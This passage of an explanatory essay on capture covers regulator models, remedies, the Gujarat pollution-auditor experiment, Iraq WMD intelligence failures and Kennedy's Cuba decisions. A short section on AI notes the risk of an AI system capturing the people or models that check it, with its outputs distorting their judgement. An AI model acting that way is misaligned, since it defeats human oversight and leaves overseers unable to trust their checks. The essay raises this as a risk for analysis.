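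If the regulator's target is fixed at 0, the study is worth only 8 to the industry, so the industry doesn't pay for it, and the legislature's average loss is 9. If the study would also move the regulator's target two points towards the industry, it is worth 44 to the industry, which then pays for it. The legislature's average loss falls to 5, of which 4 comes from the shift in the target and 1 from the remaining error. The legislature does better still by appointing a regulator who is more hostile to the industry than it is, starting at −2, and whom the study moves to 0.

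The last two rows of the table add hospitality, which costs the industry 5, provides no information and moves the regulator another two points. The industry then pays for both.

| Regulator's starting target | What moves the regulator | Final target | Legislature's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | Studies | 2 | 5 |
| −2 | Studies | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Studies and hospitality | 4 | 17 |
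| −2 | Studies and hospitality | 2 | 5 |

Tai concludes that the principal should generally prefer a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry and is open to the kind of influence that improves regulation over one who shares the principal's aims and is immune to capture. Tai illustrates this with two SEC rulemakings.

This would be difficult to apply to banking. A legislature would have to predict how far the industry could shift a regulator's views, and find someone who would respond to evidence but not to prestige or friendship. The benefit also depends on the studies reducing uncertainty. If the industry can choose its evidence as freely as the prosecutor in the courtroom model, it may shift the regulator's views without making policy more accurate.

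### Remedies

Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if the regulation does more harm than good, and weak if it does net good but less than it could. They suspect strong capture is rare, so abolishing the regulation will seldom be the right response. Their volume discusses many other remedies, and the record of bank regulation shows the limits of several.

| Remedy | How it should help | Limits |
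|---|---|---|
| Divide oversight among agencies | A firm must win over several regulators | All four banking agencies relaxed capital rules; dividing the work can also leave each agency with less expertise |
| Publish draft rules for comment | Other groups can see and challenge a proposal | The OCC received over 2,700 letters on two 2003 proposals to override state law, most of the individually written ones opposed, and kept the core of its plan |
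| Press scrutiny | Voters learn of problems and put pressure on politicians | Pressure often comes only after a disaster or scandal |
| Give consumer advocates a formal role | They offset industry's constant presence | They need expertise, legitimacy and a common purpose |
| Consult independent experts | The agency depends less on industry information | Industry can influence academics too, and the Fed dismissed Rajan's warning |
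| Recruit more widely and appoint devil's advocates | Regulators have to answer opposing arguments | Kwak doubts that any remedy will work as well against cultural capture as against bribery |
| Review by courts | Judges can strike down poorly supported rules | Somebody has to sue, and in the Citibank case the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator |
| Cost-benefit review by a White House office | A generalist body is harder for one industry to capture | Its reviews would need to cover failures to act as well as new rules |

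Kwak also suggests making former regulators wait longer before lobbying their old agencies. Laffont and Tirole warn that such restrictions can have serious drawbacks when few people have the necessary expertise. Moss and Carpenter say research on prevention is at an early stage, and much of the support for these remedies comes from case studies.

### AI companies and AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on 17 interviews with policy experts. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews and status in seven, but none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak believes bank regulators did with banks. Most did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues,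 2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but did not try to measure how far capture has gone. Both studies concern companies that influence officials and public debate through lobbying, jobs, funding and publicity. An AI system capturing the people or models that check it would be a different problem, because its own outputs would distort their judgement. This could happen without any lobbying, so stricter lobbying laws would not prevent it.

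## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: changing who pays the checker

The American energy company Enron chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000 it paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. An auditor in that position has reason to find nothing wrong even if nobody asks it to, because a client who dislikes the result can hire another auditor.

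The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. But companies still hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform in any market that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They had tested such a reform themselves on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

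### Audits that nobody believed

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting factories to submit outside audits, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor.

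The safeguards the court added seem to have done little. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

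The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following up on them. So the auditors had left the board without information more than they had deceived it.

### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new system for two years. The other 240 served as the control group and kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

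Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, using the same methods at the same places in the plant. Auditors knew the odds of a check, but the visits were unannounced, and half took place within ten days of the audit.

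In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the colleges' and averaged the gaps across several water and air pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

The researchers had a second reading from the same chimney or drain, so they could pay auditors for being right rather than just for agreeing with the boss, as in Prendergast's model.

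Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at control plants without warning the auditors. These readings did not affect anyone's pay, and the board never saw them. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at 408 plants across both groups.

### What the second readings revealed

The false reporting was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets that come out of boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors put 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

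Readings can also bunch just under a limit because plants clean up just enough to comply, or because industry has persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants can narrowly meet. In either case, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have no reason to hide how clean a plant was, so some auditors were probably writing down a number safely under the limit to save the cost of measuring.

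The new system greatly reduced both kinds of distortion. The last two rows of the table show how far the auditors' reports exceeded the colleges' findings across all the pollutants, so fully accurate reporting would score zero.

| Measure | Control plants | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
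| Excess share reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Excess share reported as just under the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and excess bunching by about 70 percent. Some auditors were evidently still inventing readings.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system. Honest firms choosing to join the new system can't explain that difference. Firms evidently reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check.

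### Did the plants pollute less?

Emissions from plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the board threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70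 percent of cases.

The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they warn these figures rest on strong assumptions.

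### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show the effect of each part of the reform, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can still secretly pay the auditor for a good report. Checks would also be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning business. An auditor whom the board assigns at random still won't measure anything if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

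The higher fee probably did little by itself to make audits honest. Auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work cost them about 26,000 more than skipping it. An auditor would therefore have made more money, on average, by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. The fee did make honest work affordable, and it may have given auditors more to lose if the board caught them cheating.

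There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus worked. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, as it should if the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump in the control group, most likely because auditors became stricter. But at about the same time, the researchers showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been and reassigned the plants, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

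The evidence that the repeat measurements improved accuracy is more tentative. When the colleges began checking control plants, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one control plant became more accurate at others. Recent checks made no such difference in the new system, where auditors had been expecting them for almost two years.

Auditors in the experiment reported much more honestly when plants no longer chose or paid them and a second team might repeat their measurements. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show that changing who pays would have been enough on its own.

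### What the reform depended on

A second team could measure the same pollution within a couple of weeks. Emissions vary from day to day, so one gap between two readings proves little, but a consistent gap over many readings is hard to explain innocently. Bank supervisors before 2008 had no equivalent check, because a second team could have redone a bank's risk calculations but could not have measured losses that had not happened yet.

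Measurements also had to be checked by someone independent. The Chinese harvests of 1958 could have been weighed again, but local leaders controlled the statistical offices that would have done the weighing. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the checks were certified to audit only a different class of plants, so they had no business to lose by reporting bad results for these plants. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that this independence might not last, since the checkers could begin to collude with the auditors over time.

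The reform also needed a regulator that the plants did not control and that would act on bad news. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the sampled plants at least once. If the board had been as lenient as the Office of Thrift Supervision, the auditors might have become more honest without any plant reducing its pollution.

Other kinds of audit may need a different arrangement. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor has to spend time learning a client's books, so assignments longer than a year might work better. Reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in markets with only a few large firms, though they add that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it.

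### More inspections changed less

The board also sent its own inspectors to plants, and the same economists tested whether more visits would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a random set of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. An earlier version of the study found that the board was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants, and to cite them for violations, than other plants in the study. But their compliance with the limits rose only slightly.

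The extra visits seem to have gone to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

Assigning auditors at random helped because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient one. Random inspections did little, since they sent inspectors to plants with little to hide when the board already had some idea of where the worst polluters were. But letting a regulator choose its targets requires trusting it, because a captured one could avoid inspecting its friends. The study also found that the board still had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

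Gujarat has since tried instruments that send live readings of particulate emissions to the board. In Surat, 344 factories were installing these instruments, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a market in pollution permits. The factories in the market cut their particulate emissions by 20 to 30 percent, and Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reports that 99 percent of them complied with the rules. Both groups were getting the instruments, so the comparison measures the effect of the market, not the monitoring.

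### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, and the changes took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board can choose who audits a plant. The plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed price.

J-PAL announced in a press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still only reading the reports and nobody was returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

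This omission matters because the researchers had expected the parts of the reform to depend on each other. Under the 2015 rules, a plant can't choose a lenient auditor, but it can still offer a bribe to the one it is assigned, and no one takes a second reading that could expose it. The experiment didn't test this version.

Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept letting firms certify their own compliance. Neither state had a court-ordered audit system to build on.

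In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. The auditor duties they list include audits assigned by a company, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This protects against a dishonest auditor but would also let a captured official overrule an honest one. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme, and the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* stated that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

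## Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003: intelligence bent towards what leaders wanted

After United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, American intelligence agencies could not check their reports on its weapons the way Gujarat's pollution board could check an auditor's reading, by sending a second team to the same chimney. In October 2002, shortly before inspections resumed, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgement. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no significant stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive the nuclear programme since 1991.

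President George W. Bush appointed a bipartisan panel, the WMD Commission, to investigate. Its *Case Study* (2005) is the fullest account of how the agencies went wrong. The commissioners blamed poor analysis and found no evidence of political pressure. Their critics reply that analysts who knew what the White House wanted did not need orders to slant their findings towards it.

The agencies began with a reasonable suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had believed, and they did not want to miss a hidden programme again. The suspicion grew until analysts were, in effect, demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons.

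### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets.

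The rocket explanation was easy to test. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors that it made such rockets from the same alloy, and the tubes in those rockets had exactly the same dimensions. The Energy Department published the details in August 2001. But the two main rocket analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center did not know the dimensions, and the center advised that rockets were a highly unlikely use for the tubes. This advice made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. In early September 2002, weeks before the estimate, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it considered the question settled.

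It was less clear whether the tubes would have worked in centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that they could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. The estimate also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

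When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove among some analysts, because they counted evidence both for and against it as support, which Bayes's rule doesn't allow.

The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau both recorded their dissent about the tubes, but only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department accepted it, citing other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. (The main documents behind the uranium reports turned out to be forgeries.) The CIA would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The estimate presented the conclusion as the view of "most agencies", although the CIA and the Energy Department disagreed about the main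 evidence for it.

An Energy Department analyst who attended the drafting meeting told the commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department. But the analyst conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He described truck-mounted factories that made biological agents. The agencies' language became firmer as his reports accumulated.

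| Date | What the agencies told policymakers |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably" continuing work on biological agents |
| December 2000 | A single credible source suggests that Iraq has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet tells senators "we know" Iraq can make agents in mobile units |
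| October 2002 | The agencies have "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

A foreign intelligence service handled Curveball and would not let Americans question him. It passed almost 100 of his reports to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent them on without vetting him. Officials there called themselves a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge his credibility. The analysts found his descriptions technically plausible, but they could not find out whether he had seen what he described.

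The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to several sources. Three other people had mentioned the factories, in one report each. One of them came from an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon's service had announced in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the service did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

Analysts also had satellite images of a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly took. They set this evidence aside, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

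In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be inventing things. At a heated meeting that December, one of the division's officers argued that nobody should rely on him, while an analyst from the CIA's weapons centre defended him. The aide who had called the meeting trusted the analyst and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The WMD Commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it moved up the hierarchy and when people put it in writing. Some officials knew about the doubts without knowing how much depended on him, and others who did know how much depended on him denied having heard the doubts.

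Secretary of State Colin Powell spent several days trying to remove weak claims from the speech he gave to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Nobody warned him about Curveball. The division chief says he raised the problem with Tenet and Tenet's deputy beforehand, but both deny it. CIA officers finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later.

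### How the caveats disappeared

*Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006), by a former federal judge who was a member of the commission, reports that the public version of the estimate omitted fifteen of the forty caveats in the classified one. Some of the omissions were accidental. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, before senators requested the classified estimate, and officials drafted the two in parallel. They lost phrases such as "we assess" when they tried to make the texts match. They also had three weeks for a job that normally takes months.

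The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found striking differences between the two versions and accused the agencies themselves of misrepresenting the intelligence. The CIA released the public paper a week before Congress was due to vote on using force.

The president's daily briefing had a similar effect. Its items were too short to express much doubt, and their headlines had no room for it. If one official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went to everyone as another item, so other readers could mistake one person's curiosity for growing evidence. Several items might also rest on the same source.

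### Whether political pressure mattered

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's main conclusions were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, as PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) recounts. According to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, objected that this finding ignored the atmosphere in which analysts worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports his point that the administration's most senior officials had already publicly announced their conclusions when they asked analysts for theirs.

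The WMD Commission questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them denied that pressure had changed their judgements. Wald accepts the finding but calls its definition narrow, since it covered only judgements that changed because policymakers intervened. Wald adds that the denials might reflect self-deception or the questions investigators asked. The commission also had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

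Pillar argues in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) that orders to slant intelligence are rare and not very effective, because officers resent them and know they are improper. Officers learn what leaders want by listening to their speeches and seeing which reports they praise. They can lose influence by writing a report that makes it harder to win support for a policy, while a welcome report brings compliments. Most judgements are matters of degree, and the evidence is often so ambiguous that a slight preference can change them. Managers question unwelcome drafts more closely, and some analysts stop writing them. These officers resemble Prendergast's yes-men, although Pillar thinks much of the adjustment is unconscious.

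Uneven review could bias what a president reads even if every analyst is honest. Suppose analysts draft 100 papers (the numbers are invented), half pointing towards Iraqi weapons and half away. If managers approve 90 percent of the welcome drafts and 50 percent of the unwelcome ones, the president receives 45 papers pointing towards weapons and 25 pointing away. Almost two-thirds of the papers then support the policy, yet every analyst can truthfully deny having changed a judgement. A president who knew the approval rates could correct for them, but one who didn't could not, like a judge who doesn't know how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

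Rovner (2012) goes further than Pillar and blames policy pressure for the flawed estimates. The timing suggests that this pressure did not start the errors. Analysts were already raising the biological estimate in 2000, under President Clinton, because of Curveball's reports, and the CIA reached its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the campaign for war. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, notes that senators, not the White House, requested the estimate, and that analysts copied much of it from earlier papers. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons, but their agreement proves little because they had shared reports with one another.

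Pressure does more to explain why nobody corrected the errors. As late as December 2000, the agencies thought Iraq had taken no major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes that the later shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence in 2002. The Energy Department's admission is stronger evidence, because it shows that the department knew what the government wanted and was reluctant to contradict it. The CIA's ombudsman defined politicization more broadly, to include manipulating judgements to please policymakers without any order from them. The commission found no politicization by that definition either, but the admission seems close to meeting it.

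Evidence on whether the CIA discouraged dissent is mixed. Analysts at its weapons centre told the commission that managers rewarded agreement with the consensus. But in an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of them said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic branch. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) emphasises two analysts who lost their posts at the centre after questioning its work, one of them for challenging Curveball. This happened in late 2003, after the invasion, so it shows how the CIA resisted correction but doesn't explain how it reached the original estimate.

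The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, presumably Pillar, who held the post from 2000 to 2005, told the commission that a "zeitgeist" had surrounded the work, but that he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion. Pillar's later argument is compatible with this, since people who already believe something need little encouragement to stop checking it. He concedes that very few cases can be proved, because nobody knows what an agency would have written under a different government. The theory of cultural capture is hard to prove for much the same reason.

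The estimate could then strengthen the beliefs that had influenced it. Before the agencies finished writing it, Vice President Dick Cheney had said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Pillar describes leaders who take intelligence shaped by their own views as confirmation of those views. The Bush administration also asked repeatedly for links between Iraq and al-Qaida, and the volume of material produced in response could suggest a connection regardless of its quality. Pillar doubts that better intelligence would have changed the minds of leaders already committed to a policy. Congress may have been easier to persuade, and it had to judge the threat from the same estimate.

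### Close to policymakers or apart from them

Intelligence officers have argued for more than seventy years about how close analysts should be to policymakers. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, contrasts two traditional positions. Sherman Kent, the founder of modern American intelligence analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance to stay objective. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, warned that policymakers would not read analysis that ignored the questions they faced.

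A 1963 estimate on Vietnam shows how closeness to leaders can distort intelligence. CIA director John McCone received a pessimistic draft soon after losing standing with President Kennedy over an estimate that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles in Cuba. He told the analysts to pay more attention to officials who thought the war was going well, and they revised the draft. McCone apologised to them after events proved the original right.

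But analysts who keep their distance still have their own opinions. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists wrongly insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Warner cites a declassified CIA history in which some of those involved recalled that they feared the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. President Nixon came to suspect that the CIA slanted its reports, which made him less likely to trust the accurate ones.

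The Iraq case doesn't clearly favour either side. The CIA was the only one of the fifteen intelligence agencies outside a larger department, yet it led the way on both the tubes and Curveball, while the bureau that dissented was part of the State Department. Personal closeness to leaders may matter more than an agency's formal position. Tenet was close enough to the administration's case to sit directly behind Powell during the UN speech.

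Wald suggests changing the standard of proof instead. Courts require more evidence to imprison someone than to stop them in the street, and analysts could require more for a finding that might start a war. In the courtroom model, a stricter judge convicted far fewer innocent people. But a higher standard would also make analysts more likely to miss a real weapons programme, as the agencies had before 1991.

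### The safeguards and their recent record

Some safeguards already existed in 2002. A 1992 law required analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations, and the agencies had a procedure for recording dissent. Tenet (2003) cited those dissents to defend the estimate. The State Department bureau's objection appeared at the end of the estimate's summary. But the estimate was ninety pages long, and readers could not learn from the phrase "most agencies" that the dissenters on the tubes included the government's nuclear experts.

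Congress reorganised the agencies in 2004 under a Director of National Intelligence. Analysts now follow written standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which protect minority views and competing analyses. An ombudsman hears complaints of bias, and agencies contributing to an estimate must state how far they trust their sources.

Curlee argues that these protections have failed since 2025. She is a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, and a severe critic of the second Trump administration. In January 2025 she relayed the administration's request for an assessment of whether Venezuela's government had directed a gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Finding that it had would have supported using a 1798 law on enemy aliens. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, concluded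 that Venezuela's government had not directed the gang to do so.

By Curlee's account, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the intelligence director, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. He refused, and Gabbard had him escorted from the building. Curlee also reports that Gabbard fired two senior analysts in May 2025 over the assessment, and that the administration later dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency for bomb damage assessments that contradicted the president.

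The written standards did not restrain the people at the top. CIA director John Ratcliffe withdrew 19 finished reports, saying they did not meet standards of objectivity. The ombudsman works inside the intelligence director's office, so a complaint about the director goes to the director's staff. The government can revoke security clearances, which many former officers need for their jobs. A panel hears appeals, but agency heads can ignore it. Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers on his first day back in office, and Gabbard revoked 37 more that August.

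The administration says it is removing political bias, and Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe found real faults, including a rushed schedule, in a disputed assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. She objects to the punishments that followed and notes that a bipartisan Senate committee had endorsed the assessment.

In July 2026 the White House released raw intelligence reports to support the claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, which contradicted the agencies' conclusion. One three-page CIA note had no date, no named office and no description of its source. The public paper of 2002 had left out some of the caveats, but readers in 2026 had almost nothing with which to judge the claim.

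The analysts did deliver an unwelcome judgement on Venezuela, and it stood, weakening the administration's case in court. The dismissals are more likely to affect later reports, but that effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the warnings analysts decide not to write. Curlee blames politicization for the White House's apparent surprise when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, but leaders may also have ignored warnings they received.

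She proposes that Congress put the analytic standards into law, require written reasons for withdrawing a report, and let the ombudsman report directly to the congressional oversight committees. She thinks it is reasonable to doubt that such a law would restrain an administration willing to bend it.

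## The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis: organised disagreement among advisers

Written standards can protect an analyst who disagrees with colleagues, but the disagreement still has to reach the person who decides. President John F. Kennedy's two crises over Cuba are the usual example of why it matters how a leader organises advisers. In April 1961 he approved an invasion that collapsed within three days. In October 1962, with many of the same advisers, he got the Soviet Union to remove nuclear missiles from the island without a war.

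### The two decisions

Under President Eisenhower, the CIA had begun preparing to land Cuban exiles who would try to overthrow Fidel Castro. CIA director Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, presented the plan to Kennedy and were its chief advocates. Bissell's own staff did most of the work of judging whether it would succeed. Secrecy kept out people who might have disagreed. The head of the CIA's analysts had no official part in the planning. When Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked to have his experts study the plan, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused.

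The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version of the plan and gave it a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said he had meant about 30 percent, but nobody gave Kennedy that number. Kennedy then had the CIA move the landing to a quieter spot, the Bay of Pigs. He had understood that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but he doesn't seem to have realised that the mountains were about 80 miles from the new site, with swamp in between.

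Kennedy did hear some objections. Senator J. William Fulbright spoke against the plan at a meeting on 4 April, but most officials present supported it. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed it in private memos but said little in the meetings. Rusk did not pass on another official's memo of protest. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces killed more than 100 of them and captured nearly 1,200.

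In October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He assembled an informal group of advisers, later called the ExComm, which worked in secret for six days. Its members argued without much regard for rank or department, and they brought in specialists such as a former ambassador to Moscow. They first concentrated on air strikes. Later in the week they split into groups to write the cases for a blockade and for an air strike. The groups exchanged papers, criticised them and rewrote their own. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings. He had public engagements, and his brother Robert recalled that people spoke more freely without him. After these discussions Kennedy chose the blockade.

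In a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George describes how two of his students compared the two decisions using a psychologist's nine principles for leading a problem-solving group. The principles include protecting minority opinions and making the group look for a second solution after it has found one. The students concluded that Kennedy broke most of the principles in 1961 and followed them in 1962, but they already knew how both decisions had turned out.

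### A less tidy contrast

Much of the familiar story comes from President Kennedy's circle, especially from *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the missile crisis. The president secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the transcripts, most of which became public in the 1990s, show that events were messier. The memoir presents Robert Kennedy as an early opponent of attacking Cuba, but on the first day of the recordings he leaned towards an invasion.

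On 27 October Moscow publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most advisers opposed such a trade, but the president argued for it. That evening he met a smaller group and then sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles would be removed. The rest of the ExComm did not learn of the promise. Theodore Sorensen, the Kennedy aide who edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the evidence of the promise from it. So the debate probably helped Kennedy choose a blockade over an air strike, but it contributed much less to the concession that helped end the crisis.

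The debate also could not correct a mistake that everyone in the room shared. The advisers weighed an invasion without knowing that the Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invading force.

Later evidence on the Bay of Pigs is more damaging to the CIA. Its planners had concluded in November 1960 that the exiles could not seize and hold a beach with an airstrip unless the American military took part. There is no sign that Bissell told Kennedy. In notes a historian later found among his papers, Dulles wrote that the planners had expected Kennedy to authorise whatever the operation needed once it was in trouble. If so, part of Kennedy's problem was that the CIA controlled the information he received, and more debate among advisers who had all heard the same CIA briefings might not have revealed what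 was missing.

The two decisions also differed in ways that had little to do with how Kennedy ran his meetings. In 1961 he inherited a plan from a popular predecessor, and an agency had staked its reputation on it. In 1962 nobody had a stake in an existing plan, and all the advisers could see the photographs. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who sat with the ExComm and disliked its methods, attributed the outcome to luck. George notes that Acheson had less influence in the ExComm than in the orderly meetings under President Truman.

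### Multiple advocacy

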